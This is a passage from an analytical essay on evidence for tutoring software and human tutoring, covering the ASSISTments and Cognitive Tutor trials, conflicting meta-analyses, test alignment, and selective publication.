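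Chance may also have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since Israni and colleagues describe the second-year effect as significantly larger than the first. Still, this is one change between two years in one set of schools, and teachers' experience made no consistent difference in the federal trial. The second-year gain in high schools is probably real, but the reason for it is unknown. This trial provides no good evidence that a school that buys the course will benefit from insisting on strict adherence to its design.

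### ASSISTments in Maine

ASSISTments is a free homework website from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, and it does much less than Cognitive Tutor. It leaves most of what VanLehn calls the outer loop to the teacher, who chooses the problems, usually from the class's own textbook, and normally gives the whole class the same ones. Students work out the problems on paper and type in their answers. The site marks each answer immediately, lets students try again and offers hints on some problems. Before the next lesson, the teacher can see a grid showing how each student did on each problem and which wrong answers were common, then spend the lesson on the problems that most of the class got wrong.

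In *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016) tested ASSISTments in Maine, which already gave every seventh grader a laptop to take home. Earlier studies had been tiny. In one, with 28 students and four days of lessons, ASSISTments had an effect size of 0.6 on a test the experimenter wrote with the teachers.

For the Maine trial, the researchers recruited 46 schools, put most of them into pairs with similar earlier scores and used a lottery to choose which school in each pair would get ASSISTments first. The other schools continued with their usual homework and got ASSISTments two years later. Teachers in the first group had a full year to practice using it. They attended three days of training the first summer and two days the next, and nearly all had at least three classroom visits from a coach on the ASSISTments team. The researchers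 included only the second year's students in the results, so the trial cannot show whether the practice year was necessary.

The final analysis included 2,850 students in 43 schools. Students in the ASSISTments schools scored 8.84 points higher than those in the comparison schools on TerraNova, a standardized mathematics test. The publisher scored the tests without knowing which group each student was in. The difference is an effect size of 0.18 (p = 0.007), and the reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.31. Students used the site for an average of 14 hours over the year, less than the 18 to 24 hours the researchers had expected.

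The effect was larger for students who started in the lower half (0.29) than for those who started in the upper half (0.12), perhaps because the stronger students were already doing their homework correctly.

A gain of 8.84 points can sound large or small depending on the comparison. It would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, cited an estimate that it equals an extra three-quarters of a year of schooling. That matches the test publisher's figures, in which average scores rise by 11.66 points a year between the start of sixth grade and the start of ninth. But scores rise only 8 points during seventh grade, and by that measure the students gained more than an extra year. "Years of learning" can be misleading because it depends on how much students normally learn in the year chosen for comparison.

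Maine was also a favourable place for the trial. Every student had a laptop, the population was mostly rural and 93 percent of the students were white. The coaches came from the team that made the product. A school with patchy internet and no coach might not get the same result.

### The North Carolina replication

The Department of Education paid for a second trial in a more varied set of schools, with local coaches supporting the teachers during the school year. Researchers randomly assigned 63 North Carolina schools, 32 to ASSISTments and 31 to their usual homework (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*). As in Maine, teachers practised for a year, and the researchers planned to measure the effect on the next year's seventh graders, in 2019–20. But schools closed in March 2020, and the state cancelled the test that the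 trial depended on.

The researchers instead gave students an online test of readiness for eighth-grade mathematics, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning*. They found no significant difference in scores (What Works Clearinghouse, *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning*, 2025). When the same students took the state's eighth-grade test in spring 2021, those from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 standard deviations higher (p = 0.011), which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.18.

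The record suggests that the researchers planned the eighth-grade test before the first test disappointed them, rather than adding it afterward in search of a better result. The charitable funder Arnold Ventures had agreed before the pandemic to pay for the extra year, and its *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024) describes the eighth-grade test as the primary outcome that the researchers had registered in advance. Arnold Ventures has an interest in the trial's success, and two of the paper's five authors run ASSISTments, but neither the funder nor those two authors had any control over the state exam.

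#### The missing students

Of the 9,073 seventh graders in the trial with sixth-grade scores on record, 5,991 also had an eighth-grade score. The share without one was 34 percent overall and almost the same in both groups.

Equal losses are reassuring, because they suggest that ASSISTments did not affect whether students took the test. They don't settle the matter, since the two groups could have lost the same number of students but different kinds of students. Suppose that ASSISTments had no effect, and that its schools scored higher only because more of their weak students were missing. The students who took the test in those schools would then have to be 0.10 standard deviations stronger for some other reason. If the full groups were equally strong, the missing students would have to be weaker by

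0.10 × 0.66 / 0.34 = 0.19

standard deviations than the missing students in the comparison schools. This difference would also have to be one that sixth-grade scores didn't reveal, because the researchers adjusted for those scores and found no significant difference in them between the groups that remained. That could have happened during a chaotic year of remote teaching, but it would take a considerable coincidence.

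The estimate of 0.10 applies only to the two-thirds of students who took the test. If the others gained nothing, perhaps because they had stopped doing schoolwork, the average effect across all students would be about 0.07.

#### The changed test

The later test measured the advantage that remained a year after seventh grade. Gains from school programs often fade, so the immediate effect may have been larger than 0.10, perhaps close to Maine's 0.18. But the only immediate measurement was the online test, which students took after their schools had closed, so its non-significant result is weak evidence about whether they had learned more.

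The pandemic may also have changed what the trial measured. When schools closed, the ASSISTments classes already had an online homework system and knew how to use it. Some of their advantage may have come from a smoother spring of remote lessons, which would not recur in an ordinary year. Eighth-grade teachers could also use the site, and may have been more likely to if their students already knew it. Nobody has separated these effects from the benefit of better homework in seventh grade.

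The Maine pattern of who benefited also did not fully repeat in North Carolina. Weaker students gained more in Maine. Arnold Ventures reports weak evidence that stronger students gained more in North Carolina, although Feng, Huang and colleagues found larger gains there among non-white students, who had started with lower scores on average.

Even with these problems, two randomized trials in different states found gains on standardized tests that the developers had not written. Few tutoring products have as much evidence. The cost was less than $100 per student, and students in North Carolina typically used the site for only 18 minutes a week, according to The Hechinger Report.

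In *Scaling Teachers' Professional Development for ASSISTments*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) later studied a version with online teacher training, which would be easier to offer widely. They had planned to assign teachers at random but instead compared 2,855 students who had ASSISTments with 2,855 matched students who did not. The effect was 0.04 (p = 0.172), or 0.10 for students who had started in the lower half. Even in classes where teachers assigned work or opened the reports as often as the program intended, the estimates were no higher than 0.07, and none was significant. Matching can't rule out hidden differences between the groups, so this is weaker evidence than the two trials, but it suggests that a school using online training should not count on the gain from Maine.

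### Four results that can look like failure

People often use "failure" for at least four different trial results that lack a clear gain. These results call for different decisions, and the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, helps tell them apart.

| Result | What the estimates look like | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| No useful effect | The interval is narrow and close to zero | ASSISTments with online training: −0.02 to 0.10 |
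| Small effect | The interval is above zero but includes only modest gains | ASSISTments in North Carolina: 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Delayed effect | Near zero at first, then clearly positive | Cognitive Tutor in high schools |
| Too imprecise to tell | The interval includes both zero and a useful gain | Cognitive Tutor in middle schools, second year |

The first row fits its example only loosely, because whether a gain is useful depends on how much money and time it takes. An effect of 0.05 might justify a free website that takes up little time, but it would be too small to justify a new textbook, four days of training for every teacher and two lessons a week in a computer room. The Baltimore result doesn't belong in the table, because those students ended up behind.

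An effect can be delayed in two ways. In RAND's high schools, it appeared with a new group of students, after the schools had had a year's practice. Researchers have to run the trial for another year to detect that kind of delay. An effect can also emerge later in the same students, for example if better algebra makes the next course easier. Researchers have to test those students again to see it. In North Carolina, they found nothing significant in 2020 and a gain in 2021. This looks like the second kind of delay, but the 2020 test was such a poor measurement that the gain may already have been there.

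Imprecision is the easiest of the four to mistake for no effect, and even large trials can be imprecise. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of schools, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many schools. A trial as precise for its size as the one in North Carolina would need about 300 schools to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05, while RAND had 147, split between two separate experiments.

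## 2009 to 2025: reviews that disagree and what explains the disagreement

When trials of similar programs disagree, researchers often combine them in a meta-analysis, converting each study's result to an effect size and averaging them. Seven meta-analyses of tutoring software between 2009 and 2025 found average effects ranging from about 0.05 to 0.76. The lowest would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and the highest to the 78th.

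Two of the reviews covered school mathematics. The education researcher Robert Slavin and two colleagues (2009) reviewed mathematics programs for middle and high schools, including Cognitive Tutor. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) covered only tutoring software, and the same two researchers reviewed studies in colleges a year later. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered all subjects in American schools. The other three reviews included students of any age. They were *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014), a review by Kulik and Fletcher, and *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (VanLehn, 2011), whose title gives its main conclusion. ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems.

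| Review | What the reviewers counted | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slavin and colleagues, 2009 | 7 evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, within a wider review of mathematics programs; standardized tests only | 0.12 |
| VanLehn, 2011 | Experiments that taught both groups the same content; comparison with no tutoring; largest effect from each study | 0.76 for software that responds to each step, 0.79 for human tutors |
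| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013 | 26 reports on school mathematics, with a broad definition of tutoring system | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2014 | College studies with any comparison group, including untaught students | About 0.35 |
| Ma and colleagues, 2014 | 107 comparisons of any design, if the comparison group was taught something | 0.43 |
| Kulik and Fletcher, 2016 | 50 evaluations against ordinary teaching, without failed implementations | 0.66 (median) |
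| Leite and colleagues, 2025 | 18 randomized experiments in US schools that met the What Works Clearinghouse's standards | 0.27 |

The reviewers often averaged different studies. VanLehn left out every study of Cognitive Tutor because the students who used it also had a different textbook and different classroom activities. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included such studies, and Cognitive Tutor accounts for 20 of their 31 comparisons with ordinary teaching. Excluding the studies makes sense for isolating the effect of the software, but including them is also reasonable because schools buy the whole course.

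The two reviews also differed in how they counted studies with several results. VanLehn used the largest effect, while Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper used the average, so a study that found effects of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 on three tests would count as 0.9 in the first review and 0.4 in the second.

### How Kulik and Fletcher reached 0.66

Kulik and Fletcher started with about 550 reports and kept 50. Most of the rest were not controlled evaluations. They kept only studies in which the program helped students while they worked on a problem, the comparison group got ordinary teaching, and the two groups' earlier scores were within half a standard deviation of each other. They also rejected studies whose tests reused questions from the lessons, as well as results from classes where the software or its administration had badly failed.

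Students with the software scored higher in 46 of the 50 studies, and by more than 0.25 standard deviations in 39.

The rule about failures had little effect on the average, though it excluded some weak results. Kulik and Fletcher counted only the second year of the RAND trial, since they regarded the first as a weak implementation. From a 1993 geometry study, they counted the classes of a teacher who had used such software before, where the effect was 0.96, and left out those of two teachers who were new to it, where the effect was −0.23. They found only four studies that reported both stronger and weaker implementations, and averaging the weaker results back in would lower the overall mean by only about 0.02.

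The rule about earlier scores, which Leite and colleagues call very lenient, is a more serious weakness. The What Works Clearinghouse accepts a difference between groups of up to 0.05 standard deviations, or up to 0.25 if the researchers adjust for it. In Kulik and Fletcher's collection, the 14 studies that did not adjust had an average effect of 0.72, and the 35 that did had an average of 0.58. This gap could be chance, but it is what one would expect if some of the students with software had started ahead.

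### The kind of test and the size of the study

The kind of test was the feature most strongly related to a study's result. The average effect was 0.73 in studies that used only local tests and 0.13 in studies that used only standardized tests. Larger studies also found smaller effects, falling from 0.78 in the smallest studies to 0.53 and then 0.30.

These two patterns overlap because large studies tended to use standardized tests. The table sorts 49 of the 50 studies by size, using the details Kulik and Fletcher list for each. It omits one study whose size was given only as five classes.

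| Students in the study | Local tests only | Standardized tests only | Both | Actual average | Average expected from the kind of test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 81 to 250 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| More than 250 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The last column assumes that size makes no difference. Every study with local tests gets an effect of 0.73, every study with standardized tests gets 0.13, and every study with both gets 0.45, which was the average for that group. For the largest studies, this gives

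(5 × 0.73 + 7 × 0.13 + 1 × 0.45) / 13 = 0.39

On this assumption, the average would still fall from 0.72 to 0.39 as studies got larger. The mix of tests therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the actual fall.

Kulik and Fletcher checked this by looking at each kind of test separately. Sample size no longer had a statistically significant relationship with the effect among the 38 studies with only local tests or among the nine with only standardized tests.

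Study size may still matter. Among the studies with local tests, the average effect falls from about 0.80 in the smallest studies to 0.62 in the middle group and 0.51 in the largest. The last group has only five studies, too few to establish a trend, but something else about large studies, such as less help from the developers, may well reduce their effects too.

Seven of the nine studies with only standardized tests evaluated Cognitive Tutor in school mathematics, so the kind of test also overlaps with the program, subject and setting. Effects were smaller in mathematics (0.40) than in other subjects (0.72), and smaller in schools (0.44) than in colleges and other adult training (0.75). Comparing averages across studies can't show which of these features explains the differences in effects.

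Comparing two tests within the same study is more informative, because the program, schools and teachers stay the same. Three evaluations of early Cognitive Tutor courses in the Pittsburgh area allow this:

| Course | Local problem-solving test | Standardized questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, 1993–94 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Seventh-grade prealgebra, 2000–01 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Eighth-grade prealgebra, 2001–02 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

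The average gap is 0.44, compared with 0.60 between the two groups of studies. The choice of test alone could therefore explain most of the difference between large and small effects. The evidence is thin, though, because researchers from the laboratory that developed the software ran all three evaluations. In the two prealgebra studies, the "standardized" test was a set of multiple-choice questions released from international, national and state exams, not a complete exam.

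Results can also differ between standardized tests. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper describe a 2001 evaluation in Miami in which Cognitive Tutor students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than other algebra students, but only 0.02 higher on the statewide test. Kulik and Fletcher record the study's effect as 0.22 and class it as a standardized-test result, but a reviewer who relied on the statewide test would have recorded 0.02.

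### How much each study should count

A meta-analyst has to decide how much weight to give each study. The usual formula is

weight = 1 / (sampling variance + variance of true effects)

The sampling variance measures how far chance could move a study's result, and it is smaller in larger studies. The variance of true effects measures how much the true effect differs across programs and settings. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, so it sets the variance of true effects to zero, while a random-effects analysis estimates that variance from the data.

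The largest study in Kulik and Fletcher's collection is the RAND trial, for which they count 9,840 students. They compare it with the second Navy test, which had 24 people. If RAND's students had been assigned individually, the sampling variances would be roughly 0.0004 and 0.3, so a fixed-effect analysis would give RAND about 750 times the weight of the Navy test. If the true effects also varied across studies with a variance of 0.08, the total variances would be 0.0804 and 0.38, and RAND would get only about five times the weight. Kulik and Fletcher report both ratios. In their main analysis, they weighted every study equally.

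The choice matters a great deal when results are far apart. If these were the only two studies, with effects of 0.20 and 3.18, the average would be:

| Weight of the RAND trial relative to the Navy test | Average of the two |
|---|---|
| 750 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 to 1 | 1.69 |

The ratio of 750 also overstates how precise the RAND trial was, because RAND assigned whole schools. The trial's standard error was probably close to 0.10, which would give a variance of about 0.01 and a ratio nearer 30.

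Kulik and Fletcher's average effect across all the studies was 0.62 with equal weights and 0.50 with random-effects weights, using pooled standard deviations. They did not report a fixed-effect average because they thought the programs and tests were too varied to share one true effect. Weighting each study by its number of students gives an average of about 0.29, but nearly half the students were in the RAND trial, so that figure largely reflects a single algebra course.

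Weighting studies equally gives the result of a typical study, while weighting them by number of students gives the result for a typical student in the collection. A school choosing a program needs results from similar schools more than it needs either average. Weighting made less difference in the review by Ma and colleagues, where the average was 0.43 with equal weights, 0.41 with random-effects weights and 0.36 with fixed-effect weights.

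Extreme results explain less of the disagreement than weighting does. Kulik and Fletcher replaced the two Navy results with a value nearer the rest of the collection and did the same with the two lowest results. The mean fell from 0.65 to 0.61, and the median stayed at 0.66. Ma and colleagues also moved two extreme results closer to the others. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper changed one effect, from a study of low achievers, from −1.57 to −0.66. None of these adjustments comes close to explaining why one review found almost no effect and another found 0.66.

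### What the comparison group was doing

The 2014 college review shows how much the alternative matters. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different set of studies.

| Comparison group | College review, 2014 | Ma and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary class teaching | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Individual human tutor | −0.25 | −0.11 |

The first row measures whether students learn more from software than from nothing, which is an easy standard to meet. The college figure of 0.86 also includes some students who studied by themselves. Ma and colleagues excluded their nine comparisons with untaught students from their main average, but Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included such comparisons.

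The last row is weak evidence that human tutors are somewhat better, and there may be no difference. The college figure comes from three studies and the other from five, and neither is statistically significant.

Subtracting one row from another does not reliably rank different ways of teaching, because the rows come from different studies. Ma and colleagues found that tutoring systems beat other teaching software by 0.57 and class teaching by 0.44, which would put other software 0.13 behind class teaching. But the older review of 165 studies found such software about 0.3 ahead of class teaching.

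The comparison group also explains why newer, more sophisticated software looked less effective in VanLehn's review. He was testing the belief that tutoring works better the more often the tutor responds. Software that responded to each step had an effect size of 0.76, but newer programs that discussed the reasoning within a step had an effect size of only 0.40.

Kulik and Fletcher found a simpler explanation. In many experiments with the newer programs, the comparison students read text taken from the program or watched recordings of other students' sessions, so they got much of the same content without the conversation. The median effect in six such reports was 0.24. When the comparison group had ordinary teaching instead, the average effect was 0.63 for the newer programs and 0.60 for the older ones.

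The smaller figure is useful to a developer because it estimates what the conversation adds to the explanations. But a school that doesn't already have those explanations would gain from both.

VanLehn concluded that software had caught up with human tutors, and the two do look similar on his evidence. But he compared both mainly with students who read and solved problems without feedback, so his results don't estimate what a school would gain by adding either kind of tutor to its normal lessons. His effect size of 0.79 for human tutors is the median of ten studies, including one of the two dissertations behind Bloom's claim. Without that dissertation, it falls to 0.68.

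### Why two reviews of school mathematics disagree

Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found an average effect of at most 0.09 in school mathematics. Kulik and Fletcher found 0.40 across 18 studies of the same subject. This is the most direct conflict between the reviews, since both of these compared software mainly with ordinary classes.

The two reviews nearly agree on standardized tests. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.10, and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the weights. They disagree on tests that teachers or researchers wrote to match the lessons, where Kulik and Fletcher found an average of 0.72 and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found only 0.10 to 0.13.

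Kulik and Fletcher attribute the disagreement to Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's rules for including studies. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper counted products such as Plato Algebra and Larson Algebra as tutoring systems, though these respond only to a student's final answer. They also included studies in which the groups' starting levels differed widely. In the study of low achievers mentioned earlier, the software group finished 1.57 standard deviations behind. Adjusting for earlier scores reduced the gap to 0.48, so more than two-thirds of the original gap had existed from the start.

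These are fair criticisms, but they don't show that the true effect is large. In the 17 samples for which Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper had adjusted results, the average effect was 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.12 under random-effects weights. Kulik and Fletcher would reply that no adjustment can correct for a gap of one standard deviation, which is probably right for the worst cases.

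The two reviews also drew on different unpublished work. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included five samples from Carnegie Learning's own reports on Cognitive Tutor, with effects of 0.45, 0, −0.23, −0.24 and −0.66. Kulik and Fletcher excluded one of the company's reports because it gave no evidence that the groups were similar at the start. Such studies may be poor, but a review without them can miss disappointing results. In Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's data, the average effect before adjustment was about 0.3 in journal articles and close to zero in everything else.

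This pattern isn't universal. Leite and colleagues found larger effects in dissertations (0.63) than in journal articles (0.19), although the dissertation estimate came from only seven results and was very imprecise.

### Do matched tests measure learning or flatter the program?

Suppose a tutoring program teaches students to turn a story about a phone bill into an equation, while a typical class spends the same weeks solving equations already written out. Both groups then take a multiple-choice exam and choose which of four numbers solves 2 + 3x = 20. The students with the tutor may have learned a valuable skill that the exam doesn't test.

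Kulik and Fletcher explain the standardized results by arguing that tutoring systems teach problem-solving, while standardized tests emphasize recognizing a correct answer. In the 1993–94 algebra study, students gained a lot in problem-solving and still did somewhat better on standardized tests, so the extra problem-solving apparently didn't hurt their standardized scores. Kulik and Fletcher had also excluded tests that reused questions from the lessons, so the large effects on local tests are not simply due to students remembering answers.

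Slavin and others who prefer standardized tests argue that if only one group in this example practised with stories, a test on stories compares students who studied the topic with students who didn't. A decent textbook on the topic would produce a large effect too. The developers or their supporters may also have written the test. An independent test gives neither group an advantage. On such tests, Slavin's review found a gain of 0.12 for Cognitive Tutor, below the 0.20 that he and his colleagues considered important.

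Both sides accept that effects are larger on matched tests. This is also true of teaching methods that need no software. Kulik and Fletcher cite a review of reciprocal teaching, in which students take turns leading a discussion of a text, with effects of 0.88 on local tests and 0.32 on standardized ones. For mastery learning, the figures were 0.57 and 0.29. The two sides disagree about what an evaluation should measure: whether students learned what the course taught, or whether they learned more of the subject than they otherwise would have.

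Kulik and Fletcher say that both kinds of test are useful, but their conclusion is weighted heavily against standardized tests. They describe most of the studies that found no significant benefit as weak in design or execution, and they list relying only on standardized tests as one of the weaknesses. That criticism goes too far, because some of the best randomized trials relied on such tests and schools have to care about exam results. Standardized tests can also detect gains from software, as they did with ASSISTments in Maine and North Carolina.

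What test questions cover seems to matter more than whether they are multiple-choice. In Kulik and Fletcher's collection, the 17 studies that used only multiple-choice or similar questions had an average effect of 0.53. If most of the nine studies with standardized tests are in that group, the local multiple-choice tests must have averaged about 0.7 or more. Students with tutoring software evidently did well on multiple-choice questions that matched the lessons. Ma and colleagues found almost identical effects on multiple-choice tests (0.26) and short-answer tests (0.25).

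Ma and colleagues also present the strongest evidence against a large gap between the two kinds of test. Under random-effects weights, the average effect was 0.41 on researchers' own tests and 0.42 on standardized ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.2, so this result is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.60 that Kulik and Fletcher found. Under fixed-effect weights, which favour large studies, the figures were 0.40 and 0.27. Among studies that used standardized tests, the small ones must therefore have found larger effects than the large ones.

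The reviews may conflict partly because Ma and colleagues had 19 comparisons with only standardized tests, from a wider range of programs, while Kulik and Fletcher had nine, mostly of Cognitive Tutor. Kulik and Fletcher's figure of 0.13 may reflect that product as much as standardized tests in general. But Ma and colleagues accepted weaker studies. Their average was 0.31 in studies that assigned students randomly and 0.54 in those that neither did so nor controlled for earlier differences between students.

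Leite and colleagues avoided that problem by accepting only randomized experiments. They found an average effect of 0.20 on standardized tests and 0.48 on researchers' own tests. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 1.12, so it neither confirms nor rules out a large gap between the two kinds of test. Timing may also be part of the explanation. The effect was 0.46 on tests given immediately after the program and 0.16 on tests given at the end of the school year.

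Their overall average of 0.27 is well below Kulik and Fletcher's, but this doesn't mean that tutoring software got worse. Of the 77 effects that Leite and colleagues collected, 61 came from standardized tests. Applying Kulik and Fletcher's averages to that mix gives

(61 × 0.13 + 16 × 0.73) / 77 = 0.25

The match is partly luck, because Leite and colleagues' own averages for the two kinds of test were closer together. Still, the choice of tests could explain nearly all the difference between the two reviews.

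The newer review also draws on narrow evidence. It covers 11 programs, and one of them, a reading tutor, supplied 39 of the 77 effects. The statistical model gives each program equal weight in the overall average, which keeps that tutor from dominating it. But the model also treats the 11 programs as a fixed set, so the very small standard error of 0.011 can't be used to predict how a different program would perform.

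A better-designed trial could settle much of the argument about tests. Researchers would randomly assign schools to a tutoring program or their usual course, then give every student several tests, including the developer's own and the usual standardized exam. The most important would be a new problem-solving test written by outsiders who had seen the goals of both courses but not the software. Graders would not know which students had used the program.

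The effect on the outsiders' test should be nearly as large as on the developer's if Kulik and Fletcher are right, but should fall most of the way to the effect on the standardized exam if Slavin is right. A test matched to the usual course would also help. If the comparison students did much better on it, the two courses would have taught different things, and results from the next year's mathematics course would show which were more useful.

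The Navy's fault-repair exercise came fairly close to this kind of independent test. School algebra has no obvious equivalent of the fleet's log of real faults, so someone outside the project would have to write the problems.

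## 2016 to 2026: why effects shrink in larger and more independent studies

Other education programs also tend to show their largest effects in small studies with matched tests. *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) compared 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programs. Effects were roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones, on experimenter-made tests as on independent ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports. These differences overlap, as they did for tutoring software, so multiplying them together would overstate their combined size. But each feature was still associated with larger effects after Cheung and Slavin controlled for the others.

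*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 randomized trials, involving 1.2 million students, from two funders: the Education Endowment Foundation in England and an evaluation centre within the US Institute of Education Sciences. Both funders have independent evaluators assign the students and analyse the results, avoid tests that closely match the program, and publish every trial whatever it finds. Although the funders had chosen programs that looked promising, the average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, or 0.04 when more precise trials were given more weight. A well-known summary of more than 800 meta-analyses had put the average for education programs at 0.40.

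Results like these have changed what researchers call a large effect. Matthew Kraft of Brown University proposed new benchmarks for trials that measure school achievement, in which an effect below 0.05 is small, one from 0.05 to 0.20 is medium, and one of 0.20 or more is large. RAND's second-year result for Cognitive Tutor in high schools would be on the border of large. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36 percent of effects on standardized tests in randomized trials were below 0.05, including zero and negative effects. He expects that many more failures remain unpublished.

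### Human tutoring at scale

The measured effects of human tutoring have shrunk in the same way, and much faster. Before the pandemic, reviews of randomized trials found average effects of 0.3 to 0.4, including 0.37 in the review by Nickow and colleagues. When schools reopened, American states and districts spent an estimated $3 billion of federal relief money on tutoring, partly because of those reviews.

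Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, then gathered 265 randomized trials, about three times as many as the largest earlier reviews. The average effect was 0.42, but it depended heavily on program size.

| Students assigned to tutoring | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 |

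For American programs measured with standardized tests, the average effects in the two largest groups were 0.21 and 0.16. The 0.16 figure is imprecise because only nine trials in the whole collection had 1,000 or more tutored students.

Studies of even larger programs, mostly without random assignment, tend to find smaller gains. Kraft and colleagues describe an evaluation of eight American districts that gave tutoring or small-group teaching to more than 12,000 students. The estimated gains were 0.03 in mathematics and 0.07 in reading, neither of them significant. In Nashville, the gain was 0.09 in reading, with none in mathematics. Britain's National Tutoring Programme produced gains of 0.06 and 0.03 for primary school children and none for students aged about 15. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found no significant gain.

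Randomized evidence since then has also been discouraging. The Hechinger Report described a trial in which 9,000 students got tutoring and 11,000 did not. The research team called the preliminary results "sobering". *About tutoring* (Pedro, 2026) reports that Huffaker and colleagues found no positive effects in a large experiment with online tutoring.

Kraft had called for schools to expand tutoring. He told The Hechinger Report that he had not paid enough attention to whether the earlier programs resembled tutoring at scale. Many of the studies of those programs had fewer than 50 students.

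A fall in effect size from 0.55 to 0.14 could mean that students learn less in large programs, or that they learn about as much and small studies exaggerate the effect. The possible causes need separate treatment because some are measurement errors and others are real losses in learning.

### Selective publication

Suppose a program has a true effect of 0.10 and many teams test it, each with about 100 students. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, would be about 0.20. A result is significant at the usual 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a team needs an estimate of at least 0.39. About 7 percent of the teams will get one by luck. On average, chance has lifted these lucky results 1.90 standard errors above the truth. If journals publish only significant gains, the published average will be

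0.10 + 1.90 × 0.20 = 0.48

The same program looks very different if each team has about 4,400 students:

| | 100 students | 4,400 students |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Smallest significant gain | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Chance of a significant gain | 7% | 92% |
| Average of the significant gains | 0.48 | 0.105 |

The program's effect was 0.10 all along, but someone who read only the published studies would conclude that it shrank by nearly four-fifths as the program grew. This apparent decline is purely a measurement error caused by selective publication, which can happen even if every team does honest work.

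Even in fairly large trials, the statistically significant results can overstate the true effect. The confidence intervals in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's collection were 0.30 wide on average, which implies a standard error of about 0.08. If the true effect were 0.06, the significant gains from such trials would average about 0.19. The funders' rule of publishing every result is therefore a large part of why the 0.06 is believable.

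It is unclear how much selective publication matters for tutoring. Kraft and colleagues found little sign that small studies with weak results were missing from their collection, or that suspiciously many results fell just inside the threshold for significance. But the average effect was 0.45 in peer-reviewed studies and 0.22 in the rest. Some of that gap may reflect timing, because the other studies were more recent and recent studies have found smaller effects. Selective publication can't fully explain why larger studies had smaller effects, since this was true in both groups.

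### Matched tests

A test matched to the material a program teaches can show a large effect that is real but narrow. Suppose a program raises scores on such a test by 0.8 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the average score rises by 0.8 × 20 = 16 percentage points.

Now the same students take a broad exam with 40 questions. The taught material accounts for 15 percent of it, or six questions, and the students do no better than before on the other 34. They gain 0.16 × 6 = 0.96, or about one extra correct answer, which is 2.4 percent of the exam. If the standard deviation on the whole exam is 15 percentage points, the effect size is

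2.4 / 15 = 0.16

The effect has fallen by four-fifths, although the students know exactly what they knew before. Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to read the 0.8 as a gain in mathematics as a whole.

In the same calculation, the effect would double to about 0.33 if what the students learned helped them answer one more of the other 34 questions. A broad test can therefore show whether a skill carries over to problems that the program did not teach, but a skill that few of its questions use will barely change the score.

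Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, examined why effects are larger on researchers' own tests than on independent ones. They analyzed students' answers to individual questions for 54 outcomes from 32 randomized trials and found that effects were 0.14 larger on researchers' tests. If a few questions closely matched to the program were responsible, the gains should be concentrated in those questions. Gains were uneven in many trials, and in one case they cite, dropping a single question reduced the effect by 40 percent. But accounting for the unevenness only narrowed the gap to 0.12. One possible reason is that a test can match a program on nearly every question, so that the gains are large and even.

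Matched tests account for less of the measured effect of human tutoring than of tutoring software. For software, Kulik and Fletcher found average effects of 0.73 on local tests and 0.13 on standardized ones. When Kraft and colleagues excluded researcher-designed tests from their collection of human tutoring studies, the average effect fell by only 0.07.

### Who takes part and who they are compared with

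Small programs can choose their students carefully, and 89 percent of the tutoring trials targeted students with low scores. Their scores vary less than those of a whole year group, so the same gain gives a larger effect size. This part of the decline comes from how effect sizes are calculated, and researchers could remove it by using a national standard deviation in every study.

Careful selection of students can also produce a real difference in effects between small and large programs. Some earlier research suggests that tutoring helps struggling students most, and the smaller programs had more students from groups that tend to struggle. The share of English learners was 13 percentage points higher than in the larger programs, and the share of students in special education was 11 points higher. A program that expands may run out of students who badly need tutoring, and then the average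 student gains less even if the teaching is just as good.

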